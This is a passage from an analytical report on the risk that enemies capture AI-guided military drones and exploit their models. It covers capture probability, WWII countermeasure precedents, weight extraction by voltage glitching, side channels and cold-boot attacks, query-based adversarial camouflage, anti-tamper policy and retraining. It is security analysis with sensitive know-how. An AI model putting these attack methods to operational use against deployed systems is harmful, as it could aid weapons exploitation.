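| V2U, a Russian attack drone | Ukraine, by June 2025 | Analysts inferred autonomous targeting from the hardware and from behaviour in combat |
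| S-71M, a Russian cruise missile | Ukraine, by August 2026 | Its Jetson Orin "may indicate" the use of AI |
| RQ-170, a US reconnaissance drone | Iran, December 2011 | Iran claimed to have decoded its data |

Footage of the HX-2 remains appeared on a Telegram channel for Russian drone developers, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Complaining About German HX-2 Drone Strikes* (2026). Such developers would know how to exploit an intact computer, but the footage doesn't establish that they got one.

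Investigators disagree even about the V2U's hardware. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) cites Ukrainian analysis that found no components for an operator to control it, while Militarnyi describes a two-way link over the mobile phone network. Russia may have built several versions. The finding about the S-71M comes from *War&Sanctions* (2026), a public catalogue of parts from Russian weapons by the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine. The agency based its cautious conclusion only on the presence of the module.

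These examinations are now routine. Bondar's study covers 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems, including processors, sensors and memory. A drone stores its weights in memory, but we can't tell from the count how many chips still held readable data.

Iran displayed an almost undamaged RQ-170 on television, even though the aircraft was stealthy and closely guarded. The RQ-170 is not reported to have carried a target-recognition network, and it predates most of the technology in this report. Iranian engineers claimed to have tricked its satellite navigation into landing it, while US officials blamed a malfunction. Iran unveiled what it called a copy in 2014, and in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials described as based on the RQ-170. Building a flying copy therefore took Iran between about two and a half and six years. That delay is a poor guide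 to how soon a captor could use stolen model weights, because a file can be copied in seconds once someone can read it.

### The law on captured models

A captor that wants to read the computer faces few legal obstacles. In the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026), the military law researcher Samuel White points out that armies have long repaired captured tanks for their own use and dismantled captured radars to learn how they work. Article 53 of the 1907 Hague Regulations recognises the seizure of movable state property that can support military operations. White sees little reason to treat a drone's software differently from its hardware, and concludes that the law apparently allows a state to extract, analyse and reverse engineer the model.

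This argument is by analogy, since those rules are much older than machine learning. Article 53 is also written for armies occupying foreign territory, whereas Ukraine recovered the Molniyas on its own territory. White acknowledges that scholars disagree about the legal basis for taking enemy equipment but considers it fairly settled that a captor may take it.

The law becomes harder to apply if the captor retrains the model and puts it into a weapon of its own. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the Protocol to review new weapons, and White thinks a substantially retrained model might need a new review. A captor that uses the weights only to design a paint scheme probably avoids that question. Article 37 of the Protocol lists camouflage and decoys as permitted ruses of war.

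White also points out that drones are only one source of models. If much of the software runs on remote servers, a captured drone may contain just a fraction of it. An army that seizes a server could get many models without capturing any weapons. The calculations below count only drones, so they leave that risk out.

### Estimating the chance of capture

Suppose each sortie has a probability q of leaving the enemy with a computer it can read, and that the sorties are independent of each other. The chance of at least one such loss in n sorties is

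P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Nobody has published q for any of these drones. If it is one in 1,000, the chance that 3,000 sorties all avoid such a loss is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the enemy has about a 95% chance of getting at least one readable computer. For any small q, it takes about 3/q sorties to reach that 95% chance. If q is one in 10,000, that is about 30,000 sorties.

A large war uses up 3,000 drones quickly. Beskrestnov told Radio NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas every month, although most presumably lack the autonomous system. If Russia sent 300 autonomous ones a month, it would reach 3,000 in ten months, and Ukraine would recover the first readable computer after a little more than three months on average. Helsing was due to build 6,000 HX-2 drones for Ukraine. If each flew one attack with the same q, the chance of at least one readable loss would be 99.8%.

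These figures are too pessimistic for a drone with good protection. A captured computer is "readable" only if it survives the crash and the enemy can defeat its protection. Survival varies from one drone to the next, so more sorties give the enemy more chances to recover a working computer. But the protection has the same design on every drone, so if the encryption holds on the first one captured, it will probably hold on the next fifty too.

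To separate the two, let q be the chance that a sortie leaves the enemy with an intact computer, readable or not, and let s be the probability that the enemy can break the protection design at all. Then

P = s · [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

As the number of sorties grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so P approaches s. With q still at one in 1,000:

| Sorties | No protection (s = 1) | Even odds of breaking it (s = 0.5) | Strong protection (s = 0.1) |
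|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 31.6% | 6.3% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50.0% | 10.0% |

The simpler formula was right for the unencrypted Molniya because s was practically 1. For a well-protected drone, limiting sorties no longer reduces the owner's risk after the first few thousand, and the risk then depends almost entirely on s.

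s is much harder to estimate than q. An air force can count the drones that fail to come back and guess from dud rates how many landed intact. But it can't calculate a frequency for s, because the design either resists this particular enemy or doesn't. The value of s is a measure of the owner's uncertainty, and it should rise over time as the enemy's laboratory gains experience and better tools. It may also depend on what the enemy learns from other products that use the same hardware. Ukrainian investigators have found the Jetson Orin in four families of Russian weapon, and what they learn from opening one may help with the rest.

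The formula also leaves out clustering and the number of intact drones the enemy needs. Losses often come in clusters. A faulty batch of detonators or a new jammer could deliver ten intact drones in a week. If intact drones always arrived in groups of ten, at the same average rate, the chance of the enemy getting any in 3,000 sorties would fall from 95% to about 26%, but it would then have ten to work on. A laboratory may need several because it can ruin some computers while learning how to open one. If it needs five, 3,000 independent sorties give it an 18% chance of getting enough, and 10,000 give it a 97% chance. Protection that uses up captured units therefore delays the enemy, even if the protection eventually fails.

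The owner may never find out that the protection has failed, because the enemy will try hard to keep any success secret. Suppose a ministry thinks it equally likely that the enemy has or hasn't read its model, and that if the enemy has, the ministry has a 20% chance of hearing about it within a year. If the year passes with no news, the probability that the enemy has read the model falls only from 50% to 44%, so a quiet year is only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

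### From capture to countermeasure

A captor who gets an intact drone still has to extract the model, design a pattern, put it on enough vehicles and decide to use it. Designing the pattern is probably the quickest step, though the captor has to test a physical version outdoors. No public case from Ukraine gives dates for the whole sequence. Some cases from the Second World War do, but they involve radio equipment.

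#### Bruneval and the foil strips

On the night of 27 February 1942, British paratroopers raided a German Würzburg radar near Bruneval on the French coast, taking its main parts and capturing one of its operators. The countermeasure usually linked to the raid is Window, strips of metal foil that bombers dropped in large bundles. Each strip was about half as long as the radar's wavelength, which made it reflect strongly, and a cloud of them hid the bombers' echoes. The Royal Air Force first used Window in an attack on Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, nearly 17 months after the raid. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, well below its usual losses.

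But Britain had the idea before the Bruneval raid. The physicist R. V. Jones, who headed British scientific intelligence on German radar and wanted the raid, had suggested dropping reflectors as early as 1937. British listeners had also picked up the Würzburg's transmissions at a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, which was enough to work out that the strips should be about 27 centimetres long. Engineers needed the captured hardware to learn how far operators could retune the set and that its designers had built in almost no defence against jamming. Britain could have made the foil without the raid, but it would have been much less confident that the Germans couldn't retune the radar to escape it.

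An attacker with surrogate models can make patterns that work, but can't be sure which ones do until it captures the target model and tests them on it. Britain was in a similar position before the Bruneval raid.

The 17 months mostly reflect caution. British scientists were ready to use the foil well before Hamburg, but commanders held it back because they feared that Germany would copy it and blind British radar. Germany had tested a similar foil and was holding it back for the same reason. An army that paints its trucks with a stolen pattern faces a similar dilemma, because the enemy will photograph the trucks, as people did with Russia's striped ones, and may retrain its detector.

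Germany then introduced the SN-2, a night-fighter radar with a longer wavelength that the existing strips barely affected. On 13 July 1944, a German Ju 88 night fighter carrying an SN-2 landed by mistake at Woodbridge in England. This time Britain was dropping longer strips within weeks. It already had the foil, the aircraft and trained crews, and had nothing left to gain from waiting. Those weeks are probably a better guide than the 17 months to how soon a countermeasure would follow a capture in a long war where both armies already experiment with camouflage against AI.

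#### The proximity fuze

The Allies were also determined not to lose the secret of the proximity fuze, a tiny radio in the nose of a shell that detected a nearby target and set off the explosive. With it, a gunner no longer had to score a direct hit or guess the flight time. The US Navy first shot down an aircraft with it in January 1943. Allied commanders then restricted it to use over water, where a shell that failed to explode would sink. They feared that Germany would copy the fuze and use it against Allied bombers, or learn how to jam it.

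In the summer of 1944, Allied commanders let gunners in England fire proximity fuzes at German flying bombs, since any duds would fall in the sea or on friendly soil. Army artillery in Europe received the fuze only in December 1944, during the German offensive in the Ardennes, so ground troops had gone almost two years without a weapon that already worked. German troops reportedly overran a store of the fuzes in that offensive, but no German copy or jammer is known to have reached the front before the surrender about five months later. Germany was short of resources by then, so its failure gives little idea of what a well-supplied laboratory could do in the same time.

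The restriction kept the secret because the fuze was valuable even over the open sea, where the enemy could never pick one up. Some military AI can also be useful while staying out of the enemy's reach. A drone that intercepts other drones over its own cities, for example, mostly comes down on friendly ground. But a drone that hunts trucks 150 kilometres behind the front has to fly over enemy territory, where the enemy can collect every dud.

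## What can a captor get out of the machine, and can it be locked?

A captured drone's value to the enemy depends mostly on the condition of its computer. If the storage is readable, as Ukrainian officials said of the unencrypted Molniya module, an engineer can copy the weights. If the storage is encrypted but the computer still starts, the captor can feed images to the network and record its responses. If the crash destroyed the computer, the captor has only parts.

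| State of the computer | What the captor gets | Nearest level of attacker knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Files readable | Weights, architecture, list of targets | Full weights |
| Files locked, computer runs | The network's answers, or at least the aircraft's reactions | Query access |
| Nothing works | Camera, processor, memory chips | Public information, plus some hardware details |

Even hardware that no longer works gives a captor a little help in choosing a surrogate model. The camera shows the image resolution and whether the drone sees infrared, and the processor limits how large the network can be. But the captor can't check whether a pattern works on the real model.

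A locked computer may also not stay locked, because a captor can store it until someone finds a flaw in that type of chip. This is one reason why s, the previous section's symbol for the chance that the enemy can break the protection, should rise over time.

### How the locks work

The basic protection is encryption at rest, which scrambles the stored model file so that nobody can use it without a key. A typical key is 256 bits long, and no computer can try all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, so attackers look for the key instead.

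A drone that works alone has to carry its model's decryption key in flight, because its processor needs the decrypted weights to analyze each picture. Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers, but they are generally far too slow for live video on a small computer. The drone therefore has to decrypt its model every time it starts, and anyone who captures a working drone has everything needed to do the same. The designer has to let the drone use the key without letting a captor read the key or the decrypted weights.

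Secure boot prevents the captor from starting the computer with a different program that copies out the weights. When the power comes on, the processor first runs a short program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip. This program checks the digital signature of the next one and runs it only if the signature is valid. That program then checks the one after it, and so on until the detector starts.

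Many chips also keep keys in a special part of the hardware. Software can use this hardware to decrypt a file but has no command for reading the key, so someone who takes over the software can use the key only while they have that chip.

The designer can add a sensor that detects when someone opens the case and a circuit that then wipes the key. Wiping the 32-byte key is enough, because the encrypted file is useless without it. The circuit needs its own power source, since a captor may disconnect the main battery before opening the case.

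Erasure on power loss is simpler. The crew loads the key into working memory before launch, and the key disappears when the power goes off. This suits an attack drone, which never has to restart in the field. However, the key survives if the drone lands with its battery connected, and a short power cut in flight would leave the drone without its model. Memory chips also keep their contents for a short time after losing power. *Deep-Freeze* (Won et al., 2021), cited in *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), used this effect in a "cold boot" attack to recover a model from a commercial device with high fidelity.

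Giving every drone its own key doesn't solve the problem either. It stops a captor from using one drone's key to open the files on another, but both drones normally carry the same model.

### Locks that failed

Apple's NeuralHash shows how quickly people can exploit a model once they can read it. Apple announced the system in August 2021 as a way to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users upload to iCloud. A neural network turns each photo into a 96-bit code, called a hash, which the system compares with the hashes of known illegal images. Apple had not yet started scanning, but the network was already on iPhones. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that a developer, Asuhariet Yvgar, found it hidden in iOS 14.3 and rebuilt it. Another user then produced two different images with the same hash, apparently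 within a day.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, took the network from a Mac. It has 1.8 million parameters, even fewer than the three million in the YOLO detector described earlier. They used the network's gradients to alter 10,000 ordinary photos, trying to give each one the hash of a picture in a stand-in database of 20,580 dog pictures, and succeeded with 91% of the photos. This was a targeted attack, the type that rarely transfers from a single surrogate, though they made it easier by choosing, for each photo, the dog picture whose hash was already closest.

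Apple replied that Yvgar had found a generic version, not the final one, and that a second, secret algorithm on its servers would check any matches before a person saw them. A drone with no radio link has neither the server check nor the human review. But NeuralHash is weak evidence about encryption, because Apple meant to let outside researchers inspect the network on the device.

Researchers at TU Berlin have produced better evidence on locks by attacking several well-protected computers with voltage glitching. This means dropping a chip's supply voltage very briefly, which can make the chip skip or garble an instruction, such as the one that refuses an unauthorised program. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, tested Nvidia's Tegra X2, the chip in the Jetson TX2 module and in earlier Tesla driving computers. With cheap, easily available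 equipment, they ran their own code at the highest level of privilege and read out keys that decrypt the chip's later start-up software. The first success took about eight hours of automated attempts, and after that they could usually repeat it in under two seconds.

The weakness was in the chip's permanent start-up program, so software updates can't easily remove it. Nvidia confirmed the result and told Bittner and colleagues that all its newer Tegra chips have countermeasures. The Jetson Orin is newer, so the attack may well fail on it.

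At the December 2023 congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, TU Berlin researchers described an attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer. According to the talk's abstract, CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), they gained full control of the system and could extract any code, any user data and a key unique to that computer. Their tools reportedly cost about €600.

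Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues later attacked the next generation, which Tesla introduced in 2023. *Glitching AP4* reports that mostly the same attack worked and that they found no new defences against it. They could make 33 attempts a second and about one in 206 succeeded, so a success took about six seconds on average. They measured this on only one chip.

Tesla stores the weights encrypted in the car and decrypts them only inside the AI processor's secure memory. But Kühnapfel and colleagues list the weights' encryption key among the things an attacker can extract, because it passes through the ordinary memory of another processor on the chip. Someone with that key and the encrypted file could presumably decrypt the weights, although the researchers don't report publishing them. The chip's root key, which never leaves the dedicated hardware, seems to be safe. The researchers advise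 designers to handle keys in such hardware wherever possible, and they expect this kind of attack to become harder.

All these researchers had an intact, powered computer and as much time as they wanted. A state laboratory with a dud drone might have both, though it would have to be more careful if opening the case could erase the key.

### Reading weights from a working chip

A captor who can't get past the encryption can try to infer the weights while the chip uses them. A processor's power consumption and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles. Each possible value of a weight would produce a slightly different signal, and with enough recordings the captor can identify the correct value as the one that fits best. Security researchers have used these side-channel attacks to extract encryption keys since the 1990s.

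In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to two Nvidia Jetson boards, including the Orin Nano, which Scaleout's truck-hunting drone uses. They ran EfficientNet-B0, a small image classifier, and recorded the chips' electromagnetic emissions.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Layers recovered | First two | First only |
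| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Time to make the recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The full network has millions of parameters. If every weight took six minutes, a detector with three million weights would take one computer about 34 years, or 1,000 computers about 12 days. A state could afford that, and Horvath and colleagues judge that extracting a full model was beyond their own resources but within those of a well-funded company or government.

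The calculation is optimistic, however, because later layers can be much harder. On the Orin Nano, each measurable value after the first layer depends on four 8-bit weights at once, so the attacker has about 4.3 billion combinations to test instead of 256. Horvath and colleagues suggest using inputs that set three of the four contributions to zero, but leave open whether this works in deep layers. The attacker also has to know the architecture and the input images. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, gives a figure of around 15 million recordings for the older Jetson.

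Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, but the owner of a drone that has crashed behind enemy lines cannot do that. Designers can add shielding or electrical noise, shuffle the order of the multiplications, or mask the numbers with random values. Masking and shuffling can slow the network down, which is a serious problem for a drone that has to steer by its output.

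The attacks have improved since 2023. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extracted weights from the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialised units that do most of the computation in modern networks, though their test network had only two layers. They also detected emissions from a desktop graphics card from a metre away, through glass. *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents an attack for recovering a single 32-bit weight exactly, after the attacker has characterised the signals, though one weight is a tiny part of a detector.

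The most sceptical analysis is *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* by Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of the *BarraCUDA* researchers. They know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device, a small computer that runs the model locally. They simulated the attack to find out why, and identified two problems that don't arise with encryption keys.

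Rounding hides many weights. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 0.0078 apart. If the chip adds either 0.001 or 0.003 to a running total of 8, it rounds the result back to 8, so the attacker can't tell the two additions apart, however clean the recording. The data also become less varied in later layers, because the network discards everything about the picture that doesn't help it decide. With fewer distinct values to compare, an attacker needs far more recordings.

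Qaiss and colleagues first assumed noise-free recordings. They needed about 5,000 recordings to make a useful copy of an eight-layer network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 weren't enough, and the computing alone cost over $5,000. YOLO detectors typically have several dozen layers.

They then added about as much noise as there was in the *BarraCUDA* measurements. With 12 million recordings, they recovered 33.9% of the weights in EfficientNet-B0's first layer exactly, and 1.7% of those in the second. The original experiment did much better partly because it used random weights instead of trained ones and assumed the attacker already knew all the earlier weights. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that better equipment probably won't be enough and that full extraction needs new techniques. They didn't test 8-bit integer weights, which drones may well use and which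 might be easier to recover.

A captor who wants to fool the drone doesn't need every weight, though. In the noise-free simulation, adversarial examples designed on the copy made from 5,000 recordings fooled the original about as often as examples designed on the original. An exact copy could take more than 150,000 recordings. The researchers also made partial copies by keeping the layers they had recovered and training the rest on their own pictures. The more layers they had recovered, the better the attacks transferred.

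It would also help the captor if the developer had started from a public model. *Kraken* points out that some developers adapt public models by changing only a small set of weights, so an attacker needs to extract only those. Fine-tuning a detector often changes all its weights, but if the developer froze the early layers, the captor can download those layers.

Locks on the finished drone also don't protect against a chip sabotaged during manufacture. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, hid one byte of a model in each Wi-Fi transmission and calculated that even their largest model would leak within two hours. They fed in the weights from outside because their test board had no room for an AI processor. The attack needs a corrupt chip designer or factory and a device that transmits, so it wouldn't work on a Molniya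 without an antenna.

### Query access to a locked computer

Even if the encryption holds, a captor who can still run the detector can put pictures in front of the camera, or feed them in through the camera's connector if the computer accepts them. At 30 frames a second, this gives 108,000 trials an hour.

The captor's simplest option is to test existing patterns on the machine. This removes the main obstacle in the deepfake experiments by Mamede and colleagues, which was identifying which altered pictures worked. A captor with 118 candidate patterns for a truck could test each from 200 angles and distances in about 13 minutes.

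It can also estimate the gradient without seeing the weights. Let L(x) be the detector's error on picture x, which the captor calculates from the confidence score. For any small change h·u, where u is the direction of the change and h its size, the slope in that direction is roughly

[L(x + h·u) − L(x − h·u)] / 2h

Each slope takes two queries to measure, so measuring one for each of the 1.2 million numbers in a 640-by-640-pixel colour picture would take about 2.5 million queries. But a truck's paint scheme doesn't need that much detail. A grid of 20 by 20 coloured squares has only 1,200 numbers, which take 2,400 queries. More efficient methods measure slopes along a limited number of random directions and combine them into an approximate gradient.

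| Task | Queries | Time at 30 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling the model on one picture, typical recent method according to NIST | Under 1,000 | About half a minute |
| Fooling the model on one picture with ECLIPSE, the less conspicuous method | About 8,000 | 4 minutes |
| One approximate gradient for a 20 by 20 pattern, from a single view | 2,400 | 80 seconds |
| Labelling 1,000 pictures in each of 25 classes | 25,000 | 14 minutes |
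| One full gradient for a 640-pixel picture, measured number by number | 2.5 million | 23 hours |

The published query counts are for digital changes to single pictures, so a pattern for a real vehicle would take longer. If the captor measures 50 random directions and averages each over 200 views, one improvement to the pattern takes 20,000 queries, or 11 minutes. A hundred improvements take about 18 hours. These numbers are illustrative, but an intact computer on a bench clearly provides enough trials for a serious attack. A printed version would still have to work outdoors, where the patches on RAND's Jeep failed at a distance.

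The captor may prefer to train a copy on the drone's outputs. It shows the drone pictures of vehicles, records the detector's outputs, and trains a network to reproduce them. Papernot and colleagues built surrogates for commercial services this way. The captor can compute gradients on the copy without limit, try the resulting patterns on the drone, and add those that fail to the copy's training pictures. This last step matters because the copy will probably match the original on ordinary trucks before it does on strange ones.

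A captor can rarely recover a model's actual weights from its outputs alone. Qaiss and colleagues note that the methods for calculating them work mainly on small, simple networks that use 64-bit numbers, and don't apply to larger image networks that use 16-bit numbers. But an attacker often doesn't need the weights. Bhatia and Meng (2022) found in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* that NeuralHash behaves almost like a linear function, which let them evade detection and produce near-matching hashes without using its parameters.

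An owner can make queries less useful by adding random noise to the input, which protected the model of Sitawarin and colleagues fairly well against 1,000 queries. But a captor who can make 108,000 queries an hour could repeat each one 100 times and average the answers, which would reduce the noise to a tenth. The owner could also set the software to stop after the drone's maximum flight time unless it receives a new key. That would limit the captor to perhaps an hour or two per drone, as long as restarting the computer didn't reset the clock.

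#### When only the aircraft's behaviour is visible

A well-designed drone might keep its bounding boxes and confidence scores inside the locked computer. The captor would then see only what the aircraft does, such as whether it turns towards a truck in a simulated flight.

How much a captor can learn depends on how fast the machine can be tested and how much detail its output gives. If each simulated approach takes ten seconds, the captor gets 360 trials an hour, compared with 108,000 at 30 trials a second. If a confidence score drops from 0.90 to 0.85, the captor can see that a change helped, but a drone that still attacks at 0.85 behaves exactly as before. Methods that use only final decisions find a picture close to the point where the decision flips and explore from there, which generally takes more queries.

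This is still enough to compare paint schemes. Testing 20 designs in 20 simulated approaches each takes a little over an hour. The measured success rates would have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so the captor could find a very good design but couldn't rank similar ones. A few more hours of testing the best candidates would separate them better.

A captor may also get more than a yes or no from the motors. In the umbrella experiments by Xie and colleagues, the drone flew forward because the box around its target had shrunk. A captor who measures such a drone's steering commands can therefore infer the box's rough position and size many times a second. The engineers in Kuzyakin's unproven account of the Hornet, who had a drone flying simulated missions on a bench, would be in about this position.

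### Anti-tamper policy and its price

The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), also known as Directive 5200.47E, sets US policy on protecting captured equipment. It remains in force and still appears in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, an official list with entries up to June 2026. The latest change listed, dated 22 December 2020, only moved responsibility for the directive to a different office.

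The directive defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical program information in US weapons. One stated purpose is to impede the development of countermeasures, which a captor of a target-recognition model would want to build. Because the definition includes delay, equipment can meet the policy even if the enemy eventually gets in, so compliance does not assure a buyer that the weights will stay secret for the model's whole service life.

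The Department of Defense calls for "cost-effective, risk-based protections", with anti-tamper only "when warranted" rather than on every weapon. Each military department decides what protection a system needs based on how much harm a compromise would do and how exposed the system will be. The department must also have the protection evaluated independently of the program that built it. The policy also covers urgent wartime purchases and exports if the equipment contains critical program information.

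The directive doesn't mention AI or model weights, so a program office has to decide whether a weights file counts as critical. A cheap attack drone is highly exposed because it is built to come down in enemy territory. A compromise can also do great harm because it affects every drone with the same model, and that harm depends little on the price of one airframe. But an office that thinks mainly about unit cost could conclude that protecting a $6,000 drone isn't cost-effective, and the directive's wording would probably allow that.

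The directive gives no prices, and the cost per drone depends heavily on numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that designing and testing the protection costs $3 million and that the parts add $150 to each drone:

| Drones built | Added cost per drone | Share of a $6,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $6,150 | 103% |
| 5,000 | $750 | 12.5% |
| 50,000 | $210 | 3.5% |

Under these assumptions, protection is too expensive for a small batch but easily affordable for a large fleet. For 5,000 drones, the decision is close. The money for 100 unprotected drones buys 89 protected ones. If a stolen model would reduce the fleet's successful attacks by 30%, the 100 unprotected drones are worth about 70. The 89 protected ones are worth about 76 if the protection has an even chance of holding, so protection is the better purchase. If the reduction would be only 10%, the unprotected drones are worth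 90 and the protected ones 84, so the buyer should get more drones instead. The calculation assumes that the enemy captures an intact drone early on, as the figures in the previous section suggest for a large fleet. To decide how much to spend on protection, a buyer needs a white-box test, which helps to estimate the damage from a stolen model.

The cheapest measures need little or no new hardware. Nvidia already offered manufacturers secure boot on the Tegra X2, so a drone maker using such a chip mainly pays for engineers to set it up. Loading the key at launch requires a small device for each crew and a way to distribute keys. The greater burden falls on the soldiers. If a crew loses its key device, its drones can't recognise a truck, and a commander who has seen that happen may order the next batch unlocked.

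Backup batteries, epoxy around the chip and sensors that detect an opened case add weight and cost. A small charge that destroys the computer would work even if the main warhead failed, but it could injure the people who assemble, carry or recover the drone. It would also need its own fuze, and some of those fuzes would fail too.

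## Can retraining make stolen weights useless?

If an enemy reads the weights of a captured drone, the owner can still replace the model on the rest of the fleet. Armies similarly change the key when they lose a cipher machine. In January 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. In the English translation in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the second is that the system "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", and the third is that its users can change the key at will. An army should therefore assume that the enemy has the machine and the manual. Only the key has to stay secret, and the army can easily replace it if the enemy gets it.

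*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this rule to neural networks. It lets a defender keep a small secret, generally on the conditions that the defender can easily replace it and that an attacker can't learn anything about it by querying the system. Weights could meet the first condition if retraining is quick, but they do badly on the second, because a captor with a running detector can train a copy from its answers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) is more lenient in accepting that a defender might keep the weights secret, but it argues that a credible test should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

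Replacing a cipher key works because knowing the old key doesn't help anyone guess the new one. A retrained network, however, has learned the same task as its predecessor, usually from many of the same pictures, so it may have many of the same weaknesses. Retraining would work like replacing a key only if attacks designed on the old version failed on the new one.

### How well attacks carry over to the next version

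Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, tested an attack on self-driving cars in the CARLA simulator. The attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car. Patterns on the screen make the victim's software steer left, right or straight on, and the attacker switches between them to lead the victim to a chosen place. The attack worked on 34 of 39 routes when the patterns were designed on the victim's own model.

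To imitate a software update, the researchers designed patterns on one version of a driving model called TCP and tested them on a second version with different internal dimensions and output layers. They then fine-tuned the second version on a 4-gigabyte driving dataset for 15 passes and tested the patterns again.

| Victim | Share of the attacker's route completed, four routes | Pattern switches that moved the steering the intended way |
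|---|---|---|
| Differently built model | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 73% to 100% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 100%, 89%, 100%, 79% | 71% to 76% |

Fine-tuning weakened the attack only slightly. The steering figure averaged 73% after fine-tuning, close to the 78% or so that Sun and colleagues got against TCP with its own weights. However, a car that ignored the screen might move the intended way about half the time by chance, and the test used only four simulated routes, a small sample. The fine-tuned model was an update of the second version, while the patterns came from the first, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how an attack on one version works on its successor.

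In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) measured how often attacks designed on a leaked model also work on a retrained one. They trained 100 versions of each of four image classifiers, including one for faces and one for skin cancer. Every version started from scratch with the same architecture and the same main training pictures. To make the versions differ, the researchers added a different mixture of unrelated artificial pictures to each class every time. They then treated one version as leaked and used its weights to design attacks that would produce a wrong label of their choice. The attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on the leaked version and 86.6% of the time on the next one.

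The 86.6% success rate after retraining is surprisingly high for targeted attacks, which rarely transfer between different architectures, but successive versions of one product are much more alike. We call the ratio of the success rate after retraining to the rate before it the carry-over, c. Here c is 86.6/97.2, or 0.89, so a complete retraining removed only about a tenth of the attack's effect.

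Google's experience with Gmail is more encouraging. Gmail uses a small network called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and send the file to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika's weights, so the attackers in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) had the same access to them as a captor would. They fooled the network 90% of the time by changing ten bytes of a file. Files designed on one network succeeded 35% of the time against another that differed only in its random starting point and the order of its training data, so c was 0.39.

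But an attacker regained close to the original success rate by training more networks of the same kind and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Changing the architecture reduced transfer further, but using a varied group of surrogates reversed much of that reduction. A captor could do the same after reading the architecture from a stolen file, as long as it could collect suitable training pictures.

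Such results differ partly because of the choice of attack. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared two ordinary networks that differed only in their starting weights. The DeepFool attack, which stops soon after a picture crosses the nearest decision boundary, cut the first network's accuracy to 1% but left the second at 88%. A stronger attack cut the first to below 1% and the second to 15%. A vendor who tests a new version only with the weaker attack could wrongly conclude that retraining had solved the problem.

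How the owner retrains also matters. Fine-tuning is the quickest option but probably changes the model least. In the car-park experiment by Wang and colleagues, a patch designed on the starting model still did most of its damage after fine-tuning. Hardening can also help the captor, because attacks designed on hardened models transfer better. *Defense That Attacks* warns that strengthening one model may weaken others. A captured hardened detector may therefore be a more dangerous surrogate for attacks on its successors.

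### Training the new version against the old one

The owner still has a copy of the stolen model, so it can generate attacks on that model and train the successor to resist them. Nasr and colleagues tried this with Magika. Training against changes of up to ten bytes lowered accuracy on normal files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes lowered it below 90%. The retrained model resisted changes up to the size it had trained on, but larger ones succeeded almost every time.

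Retraining works better against a pattern the owner has already seen, such as the metal reflectors in the radar simulation by Zhang and colleagues. But a captor with the weights can design another pattern, so the owner has to keep retraining.

Shan and colleagues propose to keep the stolen versions and use them as a filter, in a system called Neo. An attack designed on a leaked version tends to fit that version better than any other. When a picture arrives, the new model F gives it a label y. Neo then runs the picture through every leaked version F₁ to Fₖ and calculates

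Δ = max over j of [ℓ(F(x), y) − ℓ(Fⱼ(x), y)]

where ℓ is the loss for label y. For a normal picture, all the versions agree about equally well and Δ is close to zero. If a leaked version is much more confident in the label than the new one, Δ is large and Neo rejects the picture.

After one leak, the filter caught over 99% of attacks while rejecting 5% of normal pictures. As more versions leak, the attacker can design a single picture to fool all of them, which makes it fit each one less closely. Shan and colleagues counted how many leaks Neo could withstand before attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time. The number was between 7 and 11, depending on the task and the attack, and about four if Neo wasn't allowed to reject any normal pictures. One attack designed to get around the filter lowered the number for CIFAR-10 from 7.1 to 5.4.

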